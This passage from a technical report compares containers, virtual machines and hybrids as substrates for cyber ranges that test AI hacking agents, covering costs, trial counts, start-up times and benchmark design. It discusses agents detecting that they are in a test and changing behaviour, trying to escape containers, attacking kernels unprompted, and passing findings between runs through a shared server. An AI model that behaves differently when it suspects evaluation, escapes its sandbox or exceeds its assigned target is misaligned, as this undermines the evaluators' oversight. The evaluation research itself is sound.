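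A builder can hide some of these signs by deleting `/.dockerenv`, copying in boot files or running a normal start-up program. The shared kernel is harder to disguise. VMs can also be detected, for example from the names of their virtual hardware, but many companies run their servers on VMs, so detecting one is only weak evidence that the network is a test.

Real companies often use containers, so an agent that finds a web server in one has no strong reason to suspect a test. An employee workstation that has no boot files and shares a kernel with the firewall is much less plausible.

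Anyone can check for these signs with a few commands, but their effect on an agent's behaviour is mostly conjecture. An agent that suspects a test might become more cautious, take risks it would avoid on a real network, or spend its time trying to escape from the container instead of moving to the next host. Wang and colleagues found that agents often exploit flaws other than the assigned one, which makes such escape attempts credible, but they did not test whether signs of a container led the agents to switch targets.

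No published experiment appears to have isolated how recognizable signs of a container affect an agent's behavior. A researcher could test this by running the same agent many times on two copies of a container range, one that hides the obvious signs and one that doesn't, and comparing the agent's success rate, escape attempts and what it wrote about its surroundings. Comparing containers with VMs would be less informative, because using VMs would also change which attacks were possible.

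## How much time and money do containers save over repeated trials?

Containers use less memory than virtual machines and start faster, but they save little compared with the cost of running a strong AI model for hours. On a five-host range, containers might save about $160 over 81 long trials, while the model's tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) could cost nearly $7,000. The savings matter more for cheap models, short tasks and training runs.

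Containers can reduce the cost of building the range once, starting a fresh copy for each trial, and keeping that copy in memory and on disk while the agent works. They do not reduce the evaluator's other cost, the model's tokens.

### How many trials a result needs

The same agent can solve a range on one attempt and fail on the next, because models choose their words partly at random and one early choice can lead the whole attack down a different route. If the true success rate is *p*, the rate measured over *n* independent trials has a standard error of

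√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a true success rate of 30% and ten trials, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 28 points, so an evaluator who sees three successes in ten trials knows only that the true rate is probably between 2% and 58%. The formula is rough for so few trials, and an exact method gives 7% to 65%.

To narrow the interval to 10 points either way, the evaluator needs

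*n* = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81 trials

Halving the interval again takes four times as many, about 323.

Comparing two models takes even more trials. UK AISI recorded six successes in ten attempts for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on its corporate range, The Last Ones, and three in ten for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. An evaluator would need about 350 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 40%.

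Published evaluations rarely come close to these numbers. For some older models, UK AISI made only five attempts on The Last Ones with the full token budget. To get more information from each attempt, it also counts how many of the range's 32 steps the agent completed, which distinguishes a failure at step 30 from one at step 3.

More trials on one range reduce uncertainty only about an agent's success rate on that range. That rate could be very different on a network with other weaknesses, so an evaluator who has already run 81 trials may learn more from building a second range than from running another 81.

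### Building the range

Installing a Windows domain takes much longer than starting one. *Offensive Lab Environments Without the Suck*, a guide from the security company TrustedSec, gives a build time of 60 minutes for an automated Active Directory lab. NHA, a lab from the makers of GOAD with five virtual machines, should take a few hours to install, according to Ludus.

Build time matters little if the evaluator builds the range once and restores a snapshot for each trial. A three-hour build spread over 81 trials adds just over two minutes to each. Build time matters more during development, when the builder may have to repeat the installation after every mistake. Docker reuses the image layers that a change does not affect, so correcting one setting in a container often takes seconds. With virtual machines, the builder can save some of this time by taking snapshots partway through the installation.

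Staff time is usually the largest cost of building a range. UK AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 40-hour week of an engineer's work costs $4,000, far more than the servers in the budget below. Containers can reduce this cost if suitable images already exist, but someone still has to design the attack route and check that it works. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ready-made and custom ranges for evaluators who would rather buy one.

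### Starting a fresh copy

The most useful direct measurement of start times comes from De Salle's master's thesis, *Clustering hybrid cyber ranges for cybersecurity education purposes* (2023). De Salle built a range on four small Intel computers and a Raspberry Pi for less than 700 euros. He ran containers with Kubernetes and virtual machines with KubeVirt, an extension that lets Kubernetes manage both.

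One of his scenarios had an entry machine, a file server and a licence server. De Salle made a version that used only containers and a version that included a virtual machine, and started each 20 times:

| Scenario | Average start time | Range over 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| One vulnerable web application in a container | 6.6 seconds | 5.9 to 10.6 seconds |
| Small company network, containers only | 12.2 seconds | 10.8 to 12.6 seconds |
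| The same network with a virtual machine | 81.9 seconds | 78.4 to 87.3 seconds |

Including a virtual machine made the network take nearly seven times as long to start. Five virtual machines would not necessarily take five times as long as one, because a server can start several at once if it has enough processors and disk speed. The two versions of the network also ran partly on different hardware, since the container version needed the Raspberry Pi. De Salle stopped timing when Kubernetes reported that everything was deployed, but the services may have needed longer before an agent could attack them.

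*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can operate office software, reports that its containers start in under 20 seconds. Each container holds an Ubuntu desktop with a browser. The researchers chose containers over virtual machines for speed and density, but did not publish measurements of a virtual-machine version.

No published source appears to give a reset time for a Windows range with several hosts. The GOAD instructions from Ludus, for example, do not give a time for restoring the lab's snapshot. The time depends partly on what the snapshot contains. If it holds only the disks, Windows has to boot on every host, and the domain controllers must be ready before the other servers can check logins. If it also holds the memory, the hosts resume where they stopped, but their clocks may be wrong. By default, Kerberos rejects logins when clocks differ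 by more than five minutes, so the evaluator has to synchronize them before the trial begins.

The evaluator should also restore all the hosts together. Windows computers in a domain periodically change their account passwords, so a host restored alone may have an old password that the domain controller no longer accepts.

### Memory and disk during a run

Nakata and Otsuka measured their tenfold saving on hosts that were doing very little. They gave each virtual machine 1 GB of memory, installed Ubuntu 16.04 with a desktop, and put the same desktop package in a container. They compared memory, processor use and storage as they increased the number of copies. Each virtual machine reserved its memory in advance and ran a full set of background services, while each container used only what its few processes needed.

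The difference shrinks once the hosts run real workloads. Cristescu and colleagues fit about 15 containers on a server with 16 GB, or roughly 1 GB for each desktop and browser, which is as much as Nakata and Otsuka gave each virtual machine. If the office network's database needs 2 GB, it needs that much in either a container or a virtual machine, and the container saves only the memory that the guest kernel and extra services would use.

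Karagiannis and colleagues report an even larger saving. On a computer with 24 GB of memory, their ten WebGoat containers used 398 MB of memory in total, compared with 12 GB for virtual machines. But they also give 398 MB as the disk space for each container, so one of these figures may be a mistake. About 40 MB per container would be surprisingly little memory for a Java application such as WebGoat.

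Karagiannis and colleagues needed 1.2 GB of disk space for the virtual machine and 533 MB for the container image. Windows needs far more. The full GOAD lab takes up 77 GB, so ten independent copies would fill 770 GB before any snapshots. Copy-on-write clones, which store only what each copy changes, avoid most of this duplication.

Containers may also run slightly faster during a trial. Nakata and Otsuka's first Nmap scan took 138.93 seconds on the virtual machine and 113.75 seconds on the container. But the container was missing some services at that point, so Nmap may have had less to scan. Even if containers do save 25 seconds, that would hardly matter in a run that lasts for hours.

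### The price of long runs

Tokens have become a major cost because evaluators now let agents work much longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a capture-the-flag task and 100 million per attempt at The Last Ones.

These budgets include both the text the model reads and the text it writes. An agent normally sends its record of the attack back to the model before every command. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens allows about 1,000 commands. Most of those tokens are text the model has already processed, which providers can store and charge for at a much lower rate.

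A 100-million-token run costs less than the headline prices suggest because text the model reads is cheaper than text it writes. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley discusses another writer's estimate of $12,500 for one Mythos Preview attempt. The estimate priced every token at the writing rate of $125 per million, although the reading rate was $25. Crosley therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit, not the actual cost.

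UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives more realistic figures, based on the prices advertised by each model's developer:

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI ran them through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed. The cheapest model also performed much worse on the range, so these figures are prices for the same amount of text rather than for the same result.

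Shorter runs can save money but risk underestimating the agent. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where changes to the environment persist from one command to the next, as they do in a range.

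### A budget for 81 trials

Suppose an evaluator wants to run 81 trials on the office network from the earlier example, which has four targets and an agent machine. All five hosts run Linux, so containers and virtual machines can both reproduce them. Each trial uses the full 100 million tokens and lasts eight hours, which allows about half a minute for each of 1,000 commands.

*Cloud cost estimates*, from Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), prices a Linux server on Amazon's cloud with four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and a 100 GB disk at $106.11 for 730 hours, or about 14.5 cents an hour, before the agency's own charges. The estimate is unofficial, but it is good enough for comparing containers with full virtual machines.

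Each container gets 1 GB, so three copies of the range fit on one server at the density that Cristescu and colleagues report. Each virtual machine gets 4 GB, so one copy needs 20 GB and has to run on a 32 GB server that supports nested virtualization. That server is assumed to cost twice as much as the one for containers. The containers are taken to start in 12 seconds, which is De Salle's figure. Restoring and checking the range on virtual machines is assumed to take ten minutes.

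| | Containers | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one range | 5 GB | 20 GB |
| Cost of one range for an hour | $0.05 | $0.29 |
| Total running time of 81 trials | 648 hours | 648 hours |
| Total time spent on resets | 16 minutes | 13.5 hours |
| Server cost | $31 | $192 |

The virtual machines cost about six times as much to run, but the difference is only $161, or about $2 per trial. Adding the tokens gives the following totals:

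| Model | Tokens | Total with containers | Total with virtual machines | Saved by using containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $6,885 | $6,916 | $7,077 | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | $3,726 | $3,757 | $3,918 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $96 | $128 | $289 | 56% |

For a run of this length, containers save less than a tenth of the total cost if the tokens cost more than about $17 per trial. The conclusion for Opus 4.6 does not depend much on the assumptions. If each trial took 24 hours instead of eight, the virtual machines would cost about $570, still less than 8% of the total. If the range had 20 hosts, roughly the size of The Last Ones, they would cost about $770, or 10%.

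The server would also be a small part of the cost in a real evaluation with GOAD. PentestGPT v2's typical three-hour run cost $28.50, and a 32 GB server would add about 90 cents at the price assumed here.

Crashes can easily cancel the saving. A range that fails near the end of an Opus 4.6 run wastes about $85 in tokens, over 40 times what containers save on one trial. If three container ranges share a server and one agent crashes the kernel, the evaluator could lose all three runs, worth about $255, which is more than containers save over all 81 trials. Such a crash is less likely in runs that test only passwords and web applications, although strong agents sometimes attack the kernel without being asked.

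### Windows licences and larger ranges

Windows may not add much to this budget. GOAD's 180-day trial licences would last long enough, because 81 eight-hour trials take 27 days even if they run one after another. Cloud providers usually include a Windows licence in the hourly price of a Windows server. If the licence doubled the server cost, the virtual machines in the budget would cost about $385, or 5% of the total with Opus 4.6.

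Forgetting to switch off the servers can cost more than the licences. At the same prices, a 32 GB server left running for a month costs $212, more than the virtual machines cost for all 81 trials. When GOAD runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Orange Cyberdefense's stop command releases the virtual machines, so the user pays only for storage until the next trial.

Infrastructure can become a major cost when a test uses an elaborate corporate network. In 2024, a programme for testing security products used one such environment to imitate two groups of intruders. ATT&CK Evaluations' *Getting Started* puts the environment's rough cost on Amazon's cloud at $6,000 to $10,000 a month, depending on discounts and how often the systems are running. If those figures assume continuous use, 648 hours would cost between $5,300 and $8,900, about as much as the Opus 4.6 tokens. Containers would not make the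 same test cheaper, because the environment includes Windows machines.

### When the container saving still matters

An evaluator who owns a server may care less about the hourly price than about how many trials the server can run at once. A server with 256 GB of memory could hold about 50 copies of the container range but only 12 of the version with virtual machines. At eight hours per trial, 81 trials would take two batches, or 16 hours, with containers and seven batches, or about 57 hours, with virtual machines. This assumes that the server has enough processors and that the model's provider accepts about 50 agents at once. Agents that crack passwords at the same time would slow each other down.

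Start-up time matters most when each trial is short. De Salle's 82-second start would take up 0.3% of an eight-hour trial. If a trial lasts five minutes, the same start takes up 21% of the total time, compared with 4% for the 12-second container start.

Training a model on hacking tasks may take many thousands of short attempts. Over 100,000 attempts, a difference of 70 seconds means more than 1,900 hours of waiting. A developer can start the next copy while the current one is still in use, but then has to keep both in memory. During training, the model usually runs on the developer's own processors, and leaving them idle while a range starts can cost far more than the range itself.

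Capture-the-flag tasks fall in between. McFadyen and colleagues' set had 71 tasks with five attempts at each, so every model needed 355 fresh environments. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 on average for each attempt on its tasks, and always less than $60. At those prices, saving a few cents on the server is unimportant, but quick starts still let evaluators finish the set sooner.

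With a cheap model, the server can cost as much as the tokens, even on a short task. UK AISI calculated an average cost per task of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models always solved. One hour of the virtual-machine range in the budget costs $0.29.

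## Can lightweight or nested virtual machines combine the advantages of both?

Lightweight or nested virtual machines can largely combine the advantages of containers and full virtual machines when the targets run Linux. A microVM gives each host its own kernel and starts almost as fast as a container, but it generally can't run Windows. Windows targets still need full virtual machines, although shared disk images and memory snapshots can make them start much faster.

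For each hybrid, an evaluator needs to know whether every target has its own kernel, whether targets can run Windows, and how soon a fresh copy of a target is ready to be attacked.

### MicroVMs

On a Linux server, KVM usually works with QEMU, a program that supplies a virtual machine's disk controllers, network cards and other hardware. QEMU can imitate a wide range of devices, including very old ones. The guest kernel must detect this hardware and load drivers for it before services can start.

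Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in 2018, keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller program. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the program has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. It provides little more than a disk, a network connection and a text console, and it loads the guest kernel directly, without firmware or a boot loader.

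Agache and colleagues report that a microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory overhead. One server can create up to 150 microVMs per second.

These figures leave out much of what a range needs. The paper's boot test stopped timing when the guest kernel started its first program, which only signalled that it was running. The VM had no network card, and its kernel had almost no drivers. A network card added about 20 milliseconds, and the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900. A microVM running the office network's database on that kernel would take about a second to reach its first program, and the database would then need time to start.

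*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs each AI agent's job in its own Firecracker VM and gives a less precise boot time, in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

Agache and colleagues measured a memory overhead of about 3 MB per VM for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU, so Firecracker would save about 2.6 GB on a 20-host range. The Firecracker figure excludes the memory that the guest kernel and its programs need.

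In the boot test, QEMU with a similarly stripped-down kernel took only about 50 milliseconds longer than Firecracker, so most of a microVM's speed comes from the small guest system. A builder who installs a full Linux distribution with all its usual services loses much of the advantage.

Each microVM boots its own kernel, so the builder can plant a kernel flaw in the database server alone. But that kernel must have drivers for Firecracker's virtual devices, and if the recommended configuration leaves out the vulnerable code, the builder has to turn on the relevant build options. A flaw that depends on hardware Firecracker doesn't offer, such as a USB device, needs a full VM.

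Agache and colleagues say that Firecracker could not boot Windows without significant changes.

Kata Containers runs a container inside a lightweight VM that has its own kernel. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* explains that developers can keep their usual image format and Kubernetes tools. The builder of the office network could therefore reuse the Dockerfiles from the container version.

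In Kubernetes, Kata creates one VM for each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together. Containers in the same pod still share a kernel, so each target needs its own pod. Kata also supplies the guest kernel, normally the same version for every VM. A Debian image does not include Debian's kernel, and a builder who wants a specific kernel flaw has to configure a kernel with that flaw separately.

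### gVisor

gVisor also puts a separate kernel between a container and the server, but that kernel isn't Linux. It is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, that imitates Linux's system calls. Its developers wrote it from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors.

When a program in the container requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry intercepts the system call, looks up the number in its own table and returns it without involving the server's kernel. For other requests, the Sentry may have to make its own system call, but according to the gVisor documentation, it never passes the program's call directly to the server's kernel. If the Sentry does not implement a kernel feature, programs in the container cannot use it.

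This makes gVisor unsuitable for testing attacks on the Linux kernel. The Sentry doesn't contain the flawed Linux code, so even a correct exploit for that code would fail. The agent could search for a flaw in the Sentry instead, but that would test a different skill. The agent would usually need to exploit both the Sentry and the server's kernel, which share no code, to take over the server.

gVisor is more useful if the evaluator wants to test web flaws, stolen passwords or bad sudo rules and prevent the agent from taking a shortcut through the kernel. The builder still has to check that every service works, because some programs need Linux features that gVisor lacks.

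The agent can also recognize gVisor easily, because the command `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log, returns invented messages such as "Committing treasure map to memory..."

gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that containers start in milliseconds because no guest kernel has to boot. That is the developers' own claim, and it does not include the time that a web server or database needs to start. Intercepting system calls also slows down programs that make many of them. gVisor cannot run Windows.

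### System containers

A Docker container usually runs one application. A system container, such as one created with LXC, runs a normal Linux start-up program and a full set of services, so an intruder can find a task scheduler, a remote-login service and system logs there without the builder adding each one.

System containers avoid the problem of missing services, which Nakata and Otsuka had to repair. They also look more like ordinary servers to an agent that lists the running processes.

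LXC and Docker both rely on the server's kernel to separate containers, as Agache and colleagues point out. An LXC target therefore has no kernel of its own and cannot run Windows. It usually starts within seconds because it has to start services but not a kernel.

### Full virtual machines inside containers

QEMU is an ordinary Linux program, so it can run inside a container. Docker starts the container, and QEMU creates a virtual machine that boots its own operating system, which can be Windows. The container packages QEMU with its settings, and deleting the container also deletes any VM files stored in it. The builder has to give the container access to the server's KVM device, because QEMU is much slower without it.

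Putting a VM inside a container does not make it boot faster. In the best-documented recent example, *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the speed comes from the way the VMs share a disk image. The benchmark tests agents on 676 everyday desktop tasks in macOS, not on hacking, but like a Windows range it needs VMs because its operating system cannot run in a Linux container.

Each container held a macOS VM with four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 52 GB disk image. Fu and colleagues compare two ways of giving every VM its own disk:

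| | Full copy of the image | Copy-on-write |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | About 5 minutes | Under 30 seconds |
| Disk space per instance | 52 GB | About 1 GB |
| Disk space for seven instances | 364 GB | About 59 GB, including the shared image |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. If all 676 tasks ran once, one after another, saving four and a half minutes per start would avoid about 50 hours of waiting.

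The 30 seconds include booting macOS but not running the script that prepares each task. Because it includes the boot, the figure is more useful to an evaluator than Firecracker's 125 milliseconds. A Windows domain might take longer than a single desktop because several servers have to be ready.

Up to seven instances ran at once on a server with 64 GB of memory. Their VMs had 28 GB in total, so guest memory alone does not explain the limit of seven. The VMs also had 28 virtual processor cores in total, which may have mattered as much as memory.

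The virtual Macs had no Apple graphics hardware. Fu and colleagues compared how every task behaved on a virtual Mac and on a real one, and removed the tasks that behaved differently. Someone building a range could check planted weaknesses against a real installation in the same way.

### How copy-on-write disks work

With copy-on-write, many VMs read from one disk image, but each saves its changes in a separate file:

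1. The builder installs the operating system once, shuts the VM down and makes its disk image read-only.
2. For each trial, QEMU creates a nearly empty file, called an overlay, that refers to the original image.
3. When the guest reads a block of data, QEMU looks in the overlay. If the block is not there, QEMU reads it from the original.
4. When the guest changes a block, QEMU writes the new version to the overlay and leaves the original alone.
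5. After the trial, the evaluator deletes the overlay. The next trial starts with a new one.

If the original image takes up *B* gigabytes and each of *n* copies stores only the *d* gigabytes it changes, the total storage is *B* + *nd* gigabytes, compared with *nB* for full copies. Ten copies of the 77 GB GOAD lab would need about 127 GB instead of 770 GB if each copy changed 5 GB.

The saving shrinks if an agent downloads large files or encrypts a disk, because every changed block goes into the overlay. The builder must also leave the original image unchanged while any overlay depends on it, since installing an update on the original could corrupt all the copies.

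### How memory snapshots work

A copy-on-write disk avoids copying the operating system, but the guest still has to boot. A memory snapshot can skip the boot as well:

1. The builder starts the VM and waits until its services respond.
2. The hypervisor pauses the VM and saves its memory, processor registers and virtual-device state. It records the disk at the same moment.
3. For a new trial, the hypervisor creates a VM with the saved state and gives it a fresh disk overlay.
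4. The hypervisor resumes the VM, and its programs continue from where they stopped.

Some hypervisors load parts of the saved memory only when the guest needs them, so the VM can resume before the whole file has loaded. Several copies of the VM can also share unchanged memory, much as they share unchanged disk blocks.

gVisor can save and restore running containers too, so virtual machines are not the only substrate with this advantage.

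Virtual machines restored from the same snapshot are more alike than freshly booted ones, which can distort a test. For example, a memory snapshot preserves the kernel address that kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) chose at the original boot. If an agent learned that address in one trial and could pass it to a later one, an exploit there would not have to defeat KASLR. An evaluator testing kernel attacks should boot a new kernel for each trial.

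Shared services can carry this kind of information between trials. According to Cloud Native Now's account of OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents posted their findings on a package server, where agents in other runs could read and reuse them. Putting each agent in a VM would not have prevented this, because they could all still reach the package server. On a range made of identical copies, a password posted there would work in every trial.

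### Cloning domain controllers

Domain controllers need extra care because they copy changes to one another. Each controller numbers its changes, and its partners record the highest number they have received.

In GOAD, kingslanding and winterfell serve different domains but belong to the same forest, so they share some data. Suppose winterfell has sent change number 5,000, and the evaluator then restores only winterfell to a snapshot taken at number 4,000. Winterfell's next change gets the number 4,001. Kingslanding ignores that change because it has already recorded receiving everything up to 5,000. The two controllers now hold different data, possibly without an obvious error.

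A restored controller can also give a new account an identifier it has already assigned to another account. Windows uses these identifiers in permissions, so the new account might receive access meant for the old one. An agent could then appear to have found an attack route that the evaluator created by accident.

Since Windows Server 2012, a domain controller can detect its own restoration if the hypervisor gives it an identifier that changes each time. It then takes steps to avoid reusing old numbers. The evaluator should still restore the whole forest to the same moment and check that the controllers agree before starting the agent.

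Each copy of the range also needs its own isolated virtual switch. Two copies of winterfell on one network would have the same name, address and keys, and other machines could contact the wrong one.

A builder should not create a second domain by copying an existing controller and renaming it, because the copy would keep the original domain's identity and secret keys. A ticket forged for one domain might then work in both, even if the attack was supposed to require crossing a trust between them.

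### Nested virtualization on cloud servers

A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine already, so running VMs on it requires nested virtualization. Firecracker also requires this because it depends on KVM. gVisor's default mode does not need nested virtualization.

AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* describes three layers. AWS's hypervisor runs on the physical server (L0), the evaluator's hypervisor runs inside the rented machine (L1), and the range's hosts run as VMs on the evaluator's hypervisor (L2).

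Ordinary calculations in an L2 machine run directly on the processor. Some operations, such as using a virtual network card, can make the processor stop the guest and hand control to the AWS hypervisor, which passes it to the evaluator's hypervisor. Handling the request may send control back to the AWS hypervisor one or more times, so one guest operation can trigger several switches between layers.

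The sjramblings blog post *AWS Finally Launches Nested Virtualisation on EC2* estimates the performance overhead at 5–15% for work that mainly uses the processor, and possibly more for heavy disk or network use. The estimate is informal and wasn't measured on a test network. If the overhead made the VM version of the office network 15% more expensive to run, 81 trials would cost about $29 more. AWS advises customers with demanding workloads to consider bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines.

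Until February 2026, AWS customers had to rent a bare-metal server to run KVM virtual machines. Akaike notes in *I tried nested virtualization* that even the smallest bare-metal servers were quite expensive compared with ordinary instances. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) lists C8i, M8i and R8i as the instance families that supported nested virtualization at launch. AWS now lists 18 supported instance types, all with Intel processors, and charges nothing extra for the feature.

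AWS extended nested virtualization to its rented desktops in August, according to its *Amazon WorkSpaces now supports Nested Virtualization* (2026). Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already allowed it on some of their ordinary machine types.

On AWS, the evaluator's hypervisor has to be KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V. If the rented machine runs Windows, turning on nested virtualization turns off Virtual Secure Mode, which Credential Guard needs on that machine. Credential Guard may also work badly on Windows targets inside the range, as it did on Zero Energy, so a builder should test it before claiming the range includes it.

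An evaluator who starts nested VMs on a server that is already running also avoids most of the delay of renting a new cloud machine for every target. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports start-up times for a hosted sandbox, a single container, containers managed by Kubernetes, and newly rented cloud VMs. The hosted sandbox was the fastest and the cloud VMs were the slowest, by a factor of more than 100. With the heaviest workload, the gap shrank to about 1.9 times because the work itself took much longer.

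### Linux containers beside Windows VMs

A builder can also mix containers and VMs in the same network. On the office network, the web server, database and agent's machine could be containers, while the Windows workstation and OPNsense firewall remain VMs. If each container needs 1 GB of memory and each VM needs 4 GB, the mixed network needs 11 GB, compared with 20 GB if every host is a VM.

Containers and VMs can communicate normally if the builder connects them to the same virtual switches. Proxmox can run LXC containers beside full VMs, and KubeVirt can manage both through Kubernetes, as it did on De Salle's range. A mixed range uses less memory than one built only from VMs, but it still isn't ready until every VM is ready.

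In a mixed range, a Linux host with a planted kernel flaw should also be a VM or a microVM.

Mixing substrates also makes results harder to describe. If a report says only that a range has "containers and VMs", readers can't tell whether an agent attacked a Windows VM or only passed through a Linux container. Evaluators should publish each host's substrate and the point at which the agent reached it.

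### Hybrids in AI evaluations

ExploitGym, an AI security evaluation, combines the two by running most targets in containers and the kernel tasks in VMs. The VMs all use the same basic file system, so Wang and colleagues mainly had to change the kernel. They turned KASLR on or off with a boot setting and controlled access to user namespaces with a kernel setting. On a container range, either change would affect every host.

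The benchmark KEX-bench also needs separate kernels. Jang and colleagues explain that its 20 Linux vulnerabilities affect versions from the 5.x and 6.x series, so a single shared kernel could not reproduce them all. But KEX-bench and ExploitGym both test individual exploits, not movement through a network.

A test network can mix operating systems without mixing substrates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested attackers and defenders on Dante, a practice network with Linux, Windows and FreeBSD machines. Full VMs can run all three operating systems.

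No published AI evaluation appears to use microVMs for the target hosts in a large range. They would suit a Linux network in which several hosts have different kernel flaws, especially if the evaluator needs thousands of short trials. For a few long trials, ordinary VMs may be easier to build, and their extra cost would be small compared with the cost of running the model.

### Comparison of the substrates

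The start-up times below come from different tests and stop at different points, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed.

| Substrate | Own kernel for each target? | Can it run Windows? | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker containers on Linux | No | No | 12.2 seconds for De Salle's small network |
| System containers (LXC) | No | No | Usually seconds |
| gVisor | Yes, but it is not a Linux kernel | No | Milliseconds according to its developers, plus time for services |
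| Firecracker | Yes | No | Under 125 milliseconds to the first program, plus time for services |
| Kata Containers | Yes, if each target has its own pod | No | Usually somewhat longer than a plain container |
| Full VM in a container, with a copy-on-write disk | Yes | Yes | Under 30 seconds for one macOS desktop |
| Full VM, booted normally | Yes | Yes | Usually tens of seconds to minutes |
| Full VM, restored from a memory snapshot | Yes | Yes | Often seconds, plus checks on clocks and domain controllers |
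| Linux containers beside Windows VMs | Only the VMs | Yes, on the VMs | As long as the slowest VM |

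## Which published AI results rest on containers?

Most public benchmarks for AI hacking agents run their targets in Linux containers. Their results are good evidence that agents can find and exploit flaws in applications. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also recorded agents moving from host to host across container networks. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can take over a Windows domain.

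Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* lists a target running in Docker containers as one of four standard parts of a cybersecurity evaluation. That target can be a single vulnerable program or a network of services, databases and hosts, so readers can't tell from the word "Docker" alone how much of an intrusion a benchmark covers.

### Benchmarks with one target at a time

Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past security competitions, and NYU CTF Bench has 200. Some tasks have a live target, such as a vulnerable website. In others the agent gets only files, such as an encrypted message or a program whose behaviour it has to work out. Repaired versions of both benchmarks include a Compose file only "when required", according to their documentation on Ecosyste.ms. For a task without a live target, the choice between containers and virtual machines makes no difference.

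The early scores on these tasks are out of date. In the original Cybench tests of 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. In October 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, a collection of benchmarks from Alias Robotics, reported 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote that benchmarks of this kind "are approaching saturation", so they can no longer separate the strongest models.

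AutoPenBench has 33 penetration-testing tasks. The agent typically has to find a host on the network and break into it, and in some tasks also become root. CAIBench, which reuses 29 of the tasks, lists them among its Docker benchmarks, although names such as `ac_vm0` suggest virtual machines.

CVE-Bench tests AI agents on 40 known, severe flaws in web applications. According to Liu and colleagues, each target container includes a grading program that checks whether the attack had one of a fixed set of effects, such as reading the database. If two pages of an application have the same type of flaw, the grader's result does not show which flaw the agent used.

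CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs. For each flaw, the agent has to write an input that triggers it in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the fixed one. Triggering a flaw usually means crashing the program, which is only the first step in a break-in.

All these flaws are in applications or their settings, so agents would need the same skills to exploit them on virtual machines. But most of the tasks end at the first host, and solving them all does not show that an agent can use one compromised machine to reach another.

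### CyberBinGym

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses software flaws from CyberGym to test complete break-ins. It has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects. The agent gets compiled versions of a program from before and after a security fix, without the source code or a description of the flaw. It has to work out what the fix changed, trigger the flaw in the old version, and use it to run commands on a victim server.

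Each task has four containers. Two hold analysis tools, one is the victim, and one is a proxy that restricts internet access. Some of the old programs need an environment such as Ubuntu 16.04. A container can supply that system's libraries even though the server runs a much newer kernel.

| Agent | Flaws triggered | Successful break-ins | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28.11 |
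| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | $38.34 |

The 88% also roughly indicates how well current models do on CyberGym itself. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed version of the program gives a model a useful clue. On 20 tasks, Codex triggered 90% of the flaws when it had both the vulnerable and fixed versions, and 55% when it had only the vulnerable one.

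Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had broken into, with standard compiler defences turned on. Codex broke into two of them. Some of the drop came from chance and technical failures, so the defences may not account for all of it. Compilers build most of these defences into the program, so a builder can reproduce them in a container.

In CyberBinGym, the secret file on each victim belongs to root, but a set-user-ID program gives access to anyone who can run commands there. The agent needs only an ordinary account and the program's location. The benchmark therefore supports claims about breaking in through flaws in compiled programs, but not about becoming root afterwards. ExploitGym, by contrast, uses virtual machines for the tasks in which the agent has to exploit a kernel.

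### CAIBench's Docker ranges

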